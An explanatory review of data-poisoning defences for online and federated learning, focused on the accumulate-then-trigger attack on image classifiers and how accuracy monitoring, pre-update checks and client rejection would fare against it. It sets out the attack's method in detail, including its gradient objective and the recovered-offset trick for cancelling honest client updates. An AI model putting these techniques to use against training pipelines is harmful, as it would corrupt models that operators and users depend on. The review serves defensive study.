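# Defences against data poisoning in online and federated learning, and how they fare against accumulate-then-trigger attacks

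## Training on data streams and client updates that cannot be trusted

Data poisoning means manipulating training data, or the updates computed from it, to damage the trained model. It is a risk for anyone who trains on data from outside sources, and it is hardest to deal with when training never stops. For example, if a spam filter keeps learning from incoming mail, a spammer can send mail designed to mislead it.

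NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists a few documented poisoning attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to corrupt its spam classifier. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. Others submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify that family. All of these systems kept updating after their release, and the attackers relied on that. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process.

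### The two training loops

A model is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into a prediction such as a label. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are on a set of examples. The gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Training moves the weights against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far they move in each step. A validation set consists of labelled examples that the operator keeps out of training and uses to check the model.

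A norm measures how large a gradient or a change is. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The pair (3, −4) has Euclidean norm 5 and maximum norm 4.

In online learning, the operator updates the model on each new batch of data as it arrives. Write θₜ for the weights at step t, Sₜ for the new batch, β for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. One step is then

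θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − β ∇L(Sₜ; θₜ)

or in words, new weights equal old weights minus the learning rate times the gradient on the new batch. If a weight stands at 2.0, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight moves to 1.95, and the next batch starts from there. The effect of a bad batch therefore carries over into every later step. An everyday case is a shop's recommendation system, which keeps adjusting to what visitors click and buy. Recommendation is also the example that Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, give for online learning. Their paper introduced the accumulate-then-trigger attack, in which a run of small manipulations makes a model fragile and one further update step breaks it.

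Federated learning spreads training over many participants, called clients, who keep their data to themselves. For example, the maker of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word wants a model that reflects what people type, but people would rather not hand over their messages. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a round of training in three steps. The server sends the current weights to all clients or to a selection of them. Each client computes a gradient on its own data and uses it to adjust the weights. The clients then return their results, and the server combines them using an aggregation rule, a function that turns many client updates into one step.

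The simplest aggregation rule is the average. If N clients take part and client n computes the gradient Gₙ, averaging their adjusted weights gives

θₜ₊₁ = (1/N) Σ (θₜ − β Gₙ) = θₜ − β · (1/N) Σ Gₙ

This is the online step with the average of the clients' gradients in place of the batch gradient. Whether clients send new weights or gradients makes no difference here, so "client update" means either the gradient or the change in weights that one client sends in one round.

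The two loops differ in how much the operator can inspect. A person can open an online batch and see photographs or purchases, whereas a client update in federated learning is a long list of numbers. Pang and colleagues point out that a human observer cannot easily tell a malicious list from an honest one.

### What the attacker wants, and where the poison enters

Some attackers want the model to fail in general. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and other authors call it untargeted or indiscriminate. It is difficult because the attacker has to change the whole model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) illustrates the difficulty by asking how someone who controls 1% of the training data could raise the test error by 10%.

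Other attackers want the model to fail only on inputs they choose and to work normally otherwise. The best-known attack of this kind is the backdoor. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and trains the model to label them as birds. The attacker can then add the same mark to any picture of a green car to make the model label it a bird, while accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes. Most backdoors therefore require some access to the inputs at the time of use as well as to the training data. Some require only the training data, such as one that teaches the model to misread all green cars, marked or not.

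The accumulate-then-trigger attack is an availability attack, because it aims to reduce accuracy in general. It is easy to misclassify because it has a trigger, but that trigger is a batch that arrives during training.

An attacker can poison a model through its training data or through the updates that clients send. NIST uses "data poisoning" only for tampering with samples, and "model poisoning" for tampering with weights or client updates. Altered data lead to an altered update, so anything an attacker can do to a federated model through a client's data, they could also do by sending the resulting update directly. It is less clear whether data poisoning can achieve everything that model poisoning can, and the 2019 survey cites early evidence that it is the weaker method, particularly when the attacker seldom gets to take part. A defence that withstands arbitrary updates would cover both.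 A client that may send any update, alone or in collusion with others, is usually called a Byzantine client, a term from the study of faults in distributed computing.

The Byzantine client may be too pessimistic a model for some settings, because far more people may be able to feed bad data to their own phones than to rewrite the software that computes the phones' updates.

### What the attacker knows and controls

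Claims about a defence mean little unless they specify the attacker it faced. Researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model, its training data and its settings, from black-box attackers, who know next to nothing and can at most send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. In federated learning, clients can easily see the model's weights, because the server sends them to every client it selects. A client selected only occasionally holds an outdated copy between selections.

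The white-box assumption is much stronger for online learning. A visitor to a shop cannot normally read the weights of its recommendation model, but Pang and colleagues assume that the attacker can track the model's state and craft each batch to suit it. Their online results depend on this assumption.

Attackers on a stream also differ in how much they know about the data still to come. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, assume the attacker knows the entire stream, including its order, and can change at most K examples in it. They consider two goals. A "semi-online" attacker cares only about the classifier at the end of the stream, while a "fully-online" attacker tries to maximise the total error of all the classifiers along the way, as someone attacking a share-price predictor might. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*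 (2019) limits the fully-online attacker's knowledge to the stream so far. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume the attacker doesn't know the distribution the data come from either, and still report near-optimal attacks. Not knowing the future data does not seem to hinder an attacker much, at least on the learning tasks they tried.

The share of the data that the attacker controls can be a misleading figure. In one experiment, Pang and colleagues trained a model on clean data for 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and then altered every image for 2 more. The attacker's share was 100% of each batch during the attack, but 2/42, or about 4.8%, over the whole of training. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the smaller one may think the attacker was much weaker than it was.

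In federated learning, the corresponding figure is the share of malicious clients. Dou and colleagues set it to 30% by default, let the malicious clients see every client's model and have them attack in every round. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) assumes that up to half of the clients may be malicious and collude. These severe assumptions are chosen to test a defence at its limit.

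How often a client takes part also matters. A server that samples a few thousand phones per round from hundreds of millions is unlikely to pick the same phone twice, whereas in a federation of a dozen hospitals, nearly every hospital takes part in each round. An attack that needs a long run of manipulated rounds is therefore better suited to the hospital federation, unless the attacker controls so many phones that some are present in every round.

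Most studies limit the size of each manipulation, since an attacker with no limit wins trivially. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel, so that a person would not notice the change. A limit of 16/255 lets each pixel shift by about 6% of its range. For client updates, the limit applies to the norm of the whole update.

### Why a stream leaves less time for inspection

Someone who trains on a fixed dataset can spend weeks comparing each sample with all the others, removing what looks wrong, and retraining if the result is poor. The attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before training begins and cannot control the order in which they are used, because training procedures normally shuffle the data.

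Training on a stream helps an attacker and leaves the operator less time to check the data. Wang and Chaudhuri show that a change to the sample at step t influences the weights at every later step, so some positions in the stream are more useful to an attacker than others. An attacker who can watch the model can also fit each new batch to its current state. The operator has to accept or reject each batch before the model falls behind. Holding batches in a queue allows more time for checks, but the model then lags by the length of the queue, which may defeat the purpose of online training for a recommendation system.

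Some methods estimate how much each sample influences the model, but Pang and colleagues expect that many live services will save the computation and simply monitor accuracy or a similar measure. This is a reasonable choice because, as NIST notes, availability poisoning usually lowers standard performance measures enough to be detected this way. But accuracy measured after an update comes too late to stop that update. The delay matters little when a model declines over hundreds of steps, but a great deal when a single step breaks it.

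In federated learning the server is worse off still, since it never sees the training data and has only the updates to go on.

### Detecting an attack, limiting the damage, recovering

A defence can aim at detection, mitigation or recovery, and success at one does not imply success at another. Detection means noticing an attack and perhaps identifying the samples or clients behind it. Mitigation means keeping the damage small, whether or not anyone notices the attack. Recovery means repairing a model after an attack has damaged it.

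Dou and colleagues separate defences that find and exclude malicious clients from those that leave them in and reduce their influence, for example by taking the median of the clients' updates instead of the average. A median may weaken an attack without anyone learning that it happened. A detector may also correctly flag an attack one step after the damage, which is too late to prevent it but still valuable to an operator who has kept an undamaged copy of the model. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as robust if it either stays unaffected or recovers by itself. NIST describes "poison forensics" methods, which trace a detected attack back to the training samples responsible so that the operator can remove them.

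A detector's detection rate is the share of malicious items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The share of its alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service processes 100,000 batches, of which 10 are poisoned, and uses a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 9 of the poisoned batches but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.009%.

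People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates of around 1%, with a rare exception near 0.1%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends that researchers discuss false positives in relation to how common harmless cases are, so that readers can judge the workload. Making a detector less sensitive lowers the alarm rate but causes it to miss more attacks.

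In continual training, false alarms add to the workload and, if the operator discards whatever the detector flags, also remove honest data. The discarded data is probably the more unusual honest data, which may be the most useful for training. In federated learning, these losses can be large. Dou and colleagues tested existing detectors on the image dataset CIFAR-10 with no attacker present. One detector, FLAME, classified only 57% of the honest clients correctly, which with 100 clients means wrongly rejecting about 43 per round. Another, DeepSight, wrongly rejected none in the same test.

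These figures come from the developers of a competing method. They report 94% accuracy in the attack-free test for a variant of their own detector, which is hard to accept because that variant, by definition, rejects about half of the clients in every round. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful. Any detector meant for continual training should still be given this test, since most rounds will contain no attack.

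## How an accumulate-then-trigger attack works

Pang and colleagues presented the accumulate-then-trigger attack at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. The attack is meant to evade accuracy monitoring, which can catch ordinary, gradual poisoning while the model still works. They call the preparatory steps the accumulative phase and the batch that causes the final, damaging step the trigger batch. They measure success by the single-step drop, the test accuracy just before the trigger batch minus the test accuracy just after it.

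### What a single step does to the loss

Take the weights just before the trigger batch arrives. Let v be the gradient of the validation loss at those weights, and let g be the gradient of the loss on the trigger batch. With learning rate β, the update changes the weights by −βg. When the weights change by a small amount, the validation loss changes by roughly the inner product of v with that change. (To get the inner product of two lists of numbers, multiply the matching entries and add up the results.) Putting in −βg as the change gives

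validation loss after ≈ validation loss before − β (v · g)

The loss therefore falls if v · g is positive and rises if it is negative.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the validation gradient is (1, 0). A trigger gradient of (0.8, 0.6) has an inner product of 0.8 with the validation gradient, so the step lowers the loss by 0.08. A trigger gradient of (−3, 4) has an inner product of −3, so the step raises the loss by 0.3. Part of that rise comes from the gradient's Euclidean norm, which is 5, compared with 1 for the first gradient. A gradient in the same direction with norm 1, (−0.6, 0.8), would raise the loss by only 0.06.

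Clean batches normally give a positive inner product because they come from the same source as the validation set, so a step that helps on one usually helps on the other. In the online experiments of Pang and colleagues, one clean batch raised accuracy from 83.38% to 84.07%.

An ordinary attacker can change only the batch, which in turn changes g. The accumulate-then-trigger attacker also changes the weights, on which both gradients depend, so a clean batch can serve as the trigger. In the example, (0.8, 0.6) and (−3, 4) could be the gradients of the same batch of unaltered photographs on two models, one healthy and one fragile.

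The formula explains how the attacker chooses a direction, but it is a poor guide to how far accuracy will fall, because it is accurate only for small steps and a step that wrecks a model is large. Consider a model with a single weight w and a loss of 15w² on both the validation set and the trigger batch. At w = 1 the loss is 15 and both gradients are 30. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step takes w from 1 to −2, and the loss rises to 60. The inner product is positive, so the formula predicts a fall of 90, which is impossible. The step overshot the minimum because the loss was too steep for the learning rate. Some of the damage in the experiments may come from such overshooting, since Pang and colleagues do not separate it from the effect of the attacker's chosen direction.

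### Two aims in every manipulated batch

The attacker cannot set the weights directly, but every batch moves them. The attacker therefore chooses the manipulated batches, including the trigger batch if they control it, to make v · g as negative as possible when the trigger batch arrives. The accumulative phase may not raise the validation loss by more than a set tolerance. In the online experiments, Pang and colleagues applied this limit by ending the accumulative phase early if accuracy left a chosen range, for example if it fell below 80% on the image dataset CIFAR-10.

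At each step t of the accumulative phase, the attacker tries to make the manipulated batch produce a gradient that lines up with

∇L(Sₜ; θₜ) + λ ∇(v · g)

The first term is the gradient that the clean batch would have produced. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so this term keeps the model learning and its accuracy high. The second term is the gradient of the inner product v · g, which measures how v · g changes with each weight. Moving the weights against this gradient makes v · g smaller and eventually negative.

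The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. At λ = 0 the attacker imitates honest training. A large λ makes the model fragile sooner but lowers its accuracy, which a monitor might notice. In the federated experiments, a λ of 0.02 gave a good compromise.

For example, if the first term is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 20), then with λ = 0.02 the attacker aims for (1, 0.4). The model makes the same progress along the first weight as it would in honest training, but also drifts a little along the second. One drift does hardly any harm, so the attacker relies on hundreds of them adding up.

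The second term requires second derivatives, because v and g are already gradients and the attacker needs to know how they would change. This adds little computing time. Pang and colleagues report 2.47 seconds per batch for their attack and 2.33 seconds for ordinary poisoning. A bigger problem is that the attacker cannot know the final weights in advance. The method therefore evaluates the second term at the current weights and adjusts the attack at every step, so it may miss better long-term plans.

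In online learning, the attacker produces the desired gradient by adjusting image pixels, each within its limit, until the batch gradient aligns with it as closely as possible. In federated learning, a malicious client can send any gradient it chooses. It can also take the gradient of a clean trigger batch and reverse its sign. The gradient (0.8, 0.6) then becomes (−0.8, −0.6), which has the same norm but raises the loss by 0.08 instead of lowering it. Because the clean gradient and the validation gradient already point in roughly the same direction, the accumulative phase then only has to strengthen this alignment, which is easier than reversing it.

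### The fall from 82% to 28%

The best-known result comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, in batches of 100. The burn-in phase, the clean training before the attack, lasted 40 epochs (20,000 steps) and brought accuracy to 83.38%. After an accumulative phase of 1,000 manipulated steps, accuracy was 82.09%. A single step on a clean trigger batch then cut it to 27.66%.

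In this simulation of federated learning, the attacker manipulated the updates directly and did not have to find images that would produce them. The server limited the norm of the update to 10. For comparison, a poisoned trigger batch without an accumulative phase lowered the model's accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07% under the same limit.

An attacker needs the preparatory phase only if the size of updates is limited. With no limit, an ordinary attacker reduced accuracy to 10.18%, about the level of random guessing among ten classes, by multiplying the loss on one poisoned batch by 50. Accumulation lets the final step do great damage with a modest gradient, so the attack gets past clipping more easily than ordinary poisoning does.

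The number of preparatory steps makes a large difference. In a further set of federated runs, Pang and colleagues varied it and tried both clean and poisoned trigger batches:

| Manipulated steps before the trigger | Accuracy after a clean trigger batch | Accuracy after a poisoned trigger batch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.12% | 68.68% |
| 200 | 63.02% | 34.36% |
| 500 | 41.71% | 15.59% |

A clean trigger batch did no visible harm after 50 accumulation steps. A poisoned trigger batch did more damage after 200 steps than a clean one did after 500. An attacker who also controls the trigger batch can therefore finish much sooner, which leaves less time for anyone to notice the attack.

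Extending the burn-in phase of clean training from 40 to 100 epochs did not make the model safe, as the attack still reduced accuracy to about 25% or lower in several settings. With no limit on the update, 200 manipulated steps on MNIST, a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, were enough to reduce accuracy after the trigger batch to 22.49%.

The comparison with ordinary poisoning shows that an attacker can concentrate the visible damage in one step, but not that accumulation does more total damage for the same effort. The ordinary attacker in these tests gets one poisoned batch, while the accumulate-then-trigger attacker gets 1,000 manipulated steps beforehand. A thousand steps of ordinary poisoning might ruin the model just as thoroughly, although the damage would be visible to the monitor throughout.

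### Smaller drops with altered images

The results for online learning are much weaker. Here the attacker could alter only the images, within a limit on each pixel. In Pang and colleagues' first test, a clean trigger batch lowered accuracy from 80.90% to 76.94% after the accumulative phase, whereas without that phase it had improved the model slightly.

Poisoned trigger batches caused larger drops in accuracy. At the largest pixel limit tested, 10% of the range, a poisoned batch on its own lowered accuracy by 2.86 points. Adding an accumulative phase increased the drop to 6.91 points. When the attacker also kept improving the trigger batch during that phase, accuracy fell by 11.04 points, from 81.16% to 70.13%. At the stricter limit of 16/255, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 8.92 points.

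A model that loses 11 points in one step still classifies 70% of the images correctly. The gap between the two settings probably exists because a client can send any list of numbers within the size limit, while the online attacker can produce only the gradients that come from slightly altered, correctly labelled images.

The type of network made little difference. ResNet-18 normally contains batch normalisation layers, which the attack might exploit because they rescale values inside the network using statistics of the current batch. Pang and colleagues replaced them with group normalisation, which treats each image separately. The largest drop with altered images and an improving trigger batch was then 9.56 points.

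They also varied the share of images in each batch that the attacker could alter. The table below gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. A "fixed" trigger batch stays the same throughout the accumulative phase, and an "improved" one changes along with the model.

| Share of each batch altered | Accuracy before an improved trigger | Accuracy after it | Drop, improved trigger | Drop, fixed trigger |
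|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.98% | 65.95% | 12.03 | 6.67 |
| 80% | 80.30% | 68.21% | 12.09 | 5.37 |
| 60% | 78.54% | 66.14% | 12.40 | 4.02 |
| 40% | 81.31% | 73.86% | 7.45 | 2.95 |
| 20% | 81.90% | 76.41% | 5.49 | 1.89 |
| 10% | 81.37% | 75.14% | 6.23 | 2.15 |

The damage declines as the attacker's share of the images shrinks, but at 10% the improved trigger still did about 6 points of damage. The table gives no spread, but repeated runs elsewhere in the paper often differ by about a point, so the small reversals, such as 12.40 points at 60% and 12.03 at 100%, are probably noise.

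Some of these attacks were also easier to notice than the idea suggests. In one, the accumulative phase lowered accuracy by more than 5 points, from 83.38% after burn-in to 77.98% before the trigger, and an attentive operator might have stepped in then. Accuracy fell nearly as much before the trigger in the 60% case, which had the largest drop at the trigger.

The attacker's share of the whole training run is 4.76% (2 epochs out of 42), which falls to about 0.48% if the attacker alters only a tenth of each batch. This share also depends on the length of the clean training, since the same two epochs would make up less than 2% of the total after a burn-in phase of 100 epochs. The share of each batch the attacker alters, together with the number of steps the attacker can sustain it, better indicates how many users an attacker must control.

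### What the attacker has to know and control

In the federated experiments, the attacker often needs very few clients because of a technique that Pang and colleagues call the recovered offset. Their simulated server adds up the clients' updates. An attacker who controls one client and wants the total to equal some harmful update sends that update minus the sum of the other clients' updates. The honest updates then cancel out, leaving only the harmful one.

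For example, two honest clients send (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker wants a total of (−3, 4). The malicious client subtracts the honest sum (1, 1) and sends (−4, 3). The three updates then add up to (−3, 4), as if the honest clients had not taken part. Using a plain average instead of a sum is no safer, because the attacker can multiply the target by the number of clients before subtracting the honest sum.

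The trick requires the malicious client to know what the others will send in the current round before it sends its own update, and honest clients normally have no reason to reveal this. Its update may also stand out. In the example it has norm 5, against 1 for each honest update, and the gap grows with the number of honest clients whose contributions it must cancel. A limit on each client's update would restrict the attacker, because M malicious clients could then shift the total by at most M times the limit. The limit of 10 in the headline experiment applied to the combined update, so it did not restrict what the single malicious client could send.

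Pang and colleagues' simulation also treats each data point as a client, which is unusual. A batch of 100 images stands for 100 clients, so an attacker who controls one client controls 1% of the batch. Real clients usually hold many examples and may train on them for several steps before sending an update. Their updates differ because their data differ, and an attacker would find them harder to predict. Whether the attack would still work under these conditions is an open question.

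The federated attack assumes access to the random seeds as well as the weights. Seeds are the starting values from which a computer generates its random numbers, so an attacker who has them can reproduce a program's random choices. Pang and colleagues suggest that attackers could manage without the seeds, but they did not test this.

The attacker must also plan for the trigger batch, because the method uses it in its calculations at every accumulative step. This is easy if the attacker supplies the batch. If the trigger is meant to be an honest batch, the attacker needs to know its contents well before it arrives. The attacker would not need this advance knowledge if any other clean batch broke a fragile model equally well, but the experiments do not settle whether that is the case. They also leave open whether the fragility fades if a run of clean batches follows the accumulative phase.

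The attacker needs some labelled validation examples to estimate v, but the choice of examples had little effect. When Pang and colleagues drew different ones during the attack, the drop on a clean trigger batch was 4.03 points, compared with 3.95 before.

One variant requires control of a training setting as well as the data. Many training programs use momentum, where each step includes a fraction of the previous steps, so the weights keep moving in directions shared by past updates. The fraction is usually 0.9, so the effect of old steps gradually fades. In some online runs, Pang and colleagues raised it to 1.1 during the accumulative phase. The effect of old steps then grows by 10% with each new step, which can make training unstable even without an attacker.

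This change roughly doubled the drop on a clean trigger batch, from 4.03 to 8.23 points. It also produced the largest drop in that set of experiments, 11.99 points. But someone who only supplies images cannot change the settings of the operator's training program, so these runs should not count as data poisoning. Without them, the largest drop in that set is 11.04 points. The 12.40-point drop in the comparison of poisoning shares may also have to be excluded, because Pang and colleagues do not state whether those runs changed the momentum. Either way, the largest drop they report for altered images is about 12 points.

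### How it differs from backdoors, harmful ordering and deferred poisoning

A backdoored model also appears to work normally until it receives its trigger, a similarity that Pang and colleagues discuss. Unlike a backdoor trigger, however, a trigger batch changes the model's weights.

A backdoor attacker wants a high loss on the trigger inputs themselves, while an accumulate-then-trigger attacker wants the gradient on the trigger batch to oppose the validation gradient. Freezing a fragile model before the trigger batch arrives therefore prevents the planned step, but freezing a backdoored model leaves the backdoor in place.

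An attacker can also harm training without altering any examples, by choosing the order in which the model trains on them. In shuffled data, the peculiarities of successive batches tend to cancel out. But if a long run of batches contains mostly one class, the updates keep pushing the model towards that class. Pang and colleagues cite work on data ordering by Shumailov and colleagues, also from 2021. Pang and colleagues' own attack depends on order too, since each manipulated batch has to follow the one before, but it changes the contents of the batches to suit the current state of the model.

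*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) gives a recent example of harmful ordering. In its MNIST experiments, the attacker selects part of the training set and places it at the start of training in a chosen order. By the fourth epoch, all four ordering conditions had lower accuracy than normal training. The paper also tests samples specially constructed to reduce accuracy without a chosen order. After five epochs, accuracy was still substantially reduced in some conditions but had recovered almost to the clean level in others. These attacks interfere with learning from the start, so comparing the accuracy curve with an earlier run may reveal them. An accumulate-then-trigger attacker starts from a working model and tries to keep the curve flat until the last step.

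Deferred poisoning is more similar because it also produces a model that seems healthy but is fragile. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who alters a fixed training set before training begins. The attacker can see the whole training set but does not know the victim's model or interfere with training. The resulting model performs normally on clean validation images, but once in use it makes mistakes when its inputs contain small disturbances, which may come from an attacker or from natural causes such as fog and changing light.

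The method works through curvature, which measures how quickly a slope changes. Where the loss curves sharply, a small change to an image can raise it a lot, just as a small step sideways leads steeply uphill from the bottom of a narrow valley. He and colleagues alter images so that the loss stays low on both clean and altered images but curves sharply around each one. To illustrate this, they added random noise to one image 1,000 times. A clean model's loss mostly changed by 0 to 2, whereas a poisoned model's changed by 0 to 8.

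Deferred poisoning leaves a model too sensitive to small changes in its inputs, so it can fail without any further training, whereas the accumulative phase leaves a model too sensitive to a particular change in its weights. A test that adds noise to validation images might reveal the first problem but miss the second. The deferred attacker needs access to the training set in advance, while the accumulate-then-trigger attacker needs to keep observing the model.

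### Later tests of the attack

Few researchers seem to have repeated the attack on an undefended model. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) did so with altered images on CIFAR-10 in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during the accumulative phase, then to 50.4% after the trigger batch. This second drop, of about 25 points, is twice the largest in the original online experiments. However, anyone monitoring accuracy would probably have noticed the earlier loss of more than 10 points.

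The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes the attack as far more destructive than traditional poisoning but reports no new tests. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no further replications and no direct successor. The measurements of the attack therefore still come from simulations on small image datasets, not from a live recommendation service or a federation of real devices.

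## Monitoring accuracy, testing updates before use, and rolling back

The defence that requires the fewest resources is a background process that measures accuracy after each update and stops training when accuracy falls too far. Accumulate-then-trigger attacks are designed to evade this monitor.

Suppose the operator sets a floor of 80% for CIFAR-10. In the best-known federated run, the monitor would have given these readings:

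| Moment | Accuracy | Monitor with an 80% floor |
|---|---|---|
| After the burn-in phase | 83.38% | No alarm |
| After 1,000 manipulated steps | 82.09% | No alarm |
| After the trigger batch | 27.66% | Alarm |

The first alarm comes after the model has broken, so all the operator can do is restore an older copy.

A floor of 82.5% would have raised an alarm during the accumulative phase. But an attacker who knows the floor can prepare the model more gently to keep accuracy above it, and a tight floor also produces false alarms. If the operator measures accuracy on a fresh sample of 500 labelled images each time, chance alone typically shifts a reading of 83% by about 1.7 points, whereas accuracy fell by only 1.29 points over the whole accumulative phase.

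Monitors would have done better against attackers who can only alter images. When Pang and colleagues varied the attacker's share of each batch and kept improving the trigger, accuracy was already below 80% before the trigger in five of the ten runs. A monitor with an 80% floor would have had at least one step to stop each of these attacks.

### Testing each update on a copy

An operator can take the same measurement one step earlier. Before changing the live model, the operator applies the update to a copy and measures the copy's loss on trusted held-out data. With V for the held-out data and g for the gradient of the new batch, the operator accepts the update only if

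L(V; θ − βg) ≤ L(V; θ) + tolerance

and otherwise throws the copy away. The rule works equally well with accuracy in place of loss.

In the run above, the copy would have scored 27.66% after the trigger batch. The check would have rejected the update at any sensible tolerance, leaving the live model at 82.09%. Pang and colleagues tested anomaly detection and clipping but not this check, so this is an inference from their published figures. It seems fairly safe because the check directly measures the accuracy that the attack reduces, but it assumes that the held-out data are clean and resemble the data the model will receive in use.

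The extra computation depends on the size of the held-out set. Training on a batch of 100 images takes about as much computation as making predictions for 300. Testing every copy on 10,000 images would therefore increase the computation for each step more than 30-fold, while testing on 100 would add about a third. A set of 100 gives only a rough estimate of accuracy, with chance errors of around 4 points, but that is enough to detect a fall of 54 points.

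In the accumulative phase, however, accuracy fell by 1.29 points over 1,000 steps, or about one more mistake every eight steps on a test set of 10,000 images. A tolerance strict enough to reject such steps would also reject many honest ones. The operator could instead reject any copy that is more than 1 point less accurate than the best earlier model. That would have interrupted this run, but the attacker can respond by lowering λ, the weight given to making the model fragile, and taking more steps.

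So the check should catch the trigger step but miss the preparation, leaving the operator with a fragile model that still works. The experiments don't show whether other clean batches would break the model too. If they would, the check will reject one clean batch after another, and the attacker will have stalled training, though the model will still work. A run of rejected batches would at least warn the operator, because a healthy model seldom gets worse on ordinary data.

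An attacker could also try to spread the damage over several steps, each within the tolerance, but this is a return to gradual poisoning, which the ordinary monitor can handle. With a tolerance of 1 point per step and a floor of 80%, the two defences together stop training before measured accuracy can fall below 79%.

### Rejecting the updates of individual clients

In federated learning, the server can test each client's update separately and leave out the harmful ones. *FedGraM* (2025) describes an error-based version called RONI. For each client, the server compares the new global model's error rate on a validation set with and without that client's update. It then removes the clients whose updates raise the error most and combines the remaining updates. Loss-based rejection compares losses instead, which is more sensitive because a prediction can become less confident without becoming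 wrong.

With 100 clients, the server has to build and test 101 models per round, one with every client's update and 100 that each leave out a different client's. It also needs labelled data, which many servers lack. *Don't Reach for the Stars* (2025) gives this lack of data as the reason many robust aggregation methods rely only on distances between updates.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapted two defences against data poisoning to reject client updates. One worked well in some cases, but in others neither gave enough protection.

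A more recent comparison is more favourable. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 20% of the clients malicious. The attackers built their updates from the average of the honest clients' updates. Under plain averaging, the attack reduced accuracy from 65.55% to 52.27%, close to the 50% of random guessing. With Class-Balanced FL, a method that tests client models on data held by the server, accuracy fell only from 63.37% to 62.43%. Without an attack, Class-Balanced FL was about 2 points less accurate than plain averaging.

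GuardFed, Li and colleagues' method, kept accuracy at 65.81% under the same attack. It scores each client by how fairly its model treats different groups in the server's data and how well its update agrees with one the server computes. The server held only 1% of the original training data and generated synthetic samples amounting to another 4%. Needing so little clean data makes the method more realistic, though synthetic samples can't supply kinds of examples missing from the original 1%. The results come from the method's developers, who tested it on a task where the best model beats guessing by only 16 percentage points.

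None of these attacks prepares the model over many rounds, and neither do those in *Robust FL via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), where clients train on wrong labels, reverse the sign of their updates or add random noise. We can therefore only infer how client-level rejection would fare against an accumulate-then-trigger attack, and there are two reasons for doubt.

One problem is that when the trigger batch is clean, there may be no malicious client to reject. In the run that ended at 27.66%, the trigger updates were honest and the damage came from the state of the model, so removing the worst few clients would probably leave a combined update that still did great harm.

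Zeno, an aggregation rule from 2018, shows the problem clearly. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give each update u the score

score = loss before − loss after a trial step with u − ρ‖u‖²

where ρ is a small constant that penalises large updates. The server ranks the updates, drops the b lowest and averages the rest. Suppose a trial step with an ordinary update of norm 1 lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.49. With ρ = 0.0005, the value in their experiments, its score is 0.0095. If an update of norm 10 raises the loss from 0.50 to 2.00, its score is −1.55.

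The ranking lets Zeno cope with a majority of faulty clients, provided that b is at least their number and at least one client is honest. Scoring also takes little compute. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the server used only 4 images per round to compute the scores, and with no faulty clients the model learned as fast as under averaging. But because Zeno only ranks updates, it averages the best of them even if all 20 in a round score below zero. An operator worried about trigger batches would want to add a minimum score, so that the server can skip a round altogether. GuardFed already has such a threshold.

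The other reason for doubt is that updates that are harmless individually can do harm when combined. Take the model with a single weight w = 1, a loss of 15w² and a learning rate of 0.1, and suppose that 100 clients each send a gradient of 0.3, which the server adds up. A trial step with one update moves the weight to 0.97 and lowers the loss from 15 to about 14.1, so every client passes. The combined step moves the weight to −2 and raises the loss to 60. The server should therefore test the combined update, whether or not it tests updates individually, and this adds only one test per round.

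### Probing for fragility

The accumulative phase leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so an operator who wants to detect it has to measure something else. One option is to run trial updates. The operator copies the model, trains the copy on one batch from a trusted store, measures the loss and discards the copy, then repeats this with other batches and looks at the highest loss.

In the published figures, a clean batch slightly improved the healthy model and broke the fragile one, so the signal could be large. But the attacker prepared the fragile model for that particular batch, and the probe will find nothing unless other clean batches have a similar effect.

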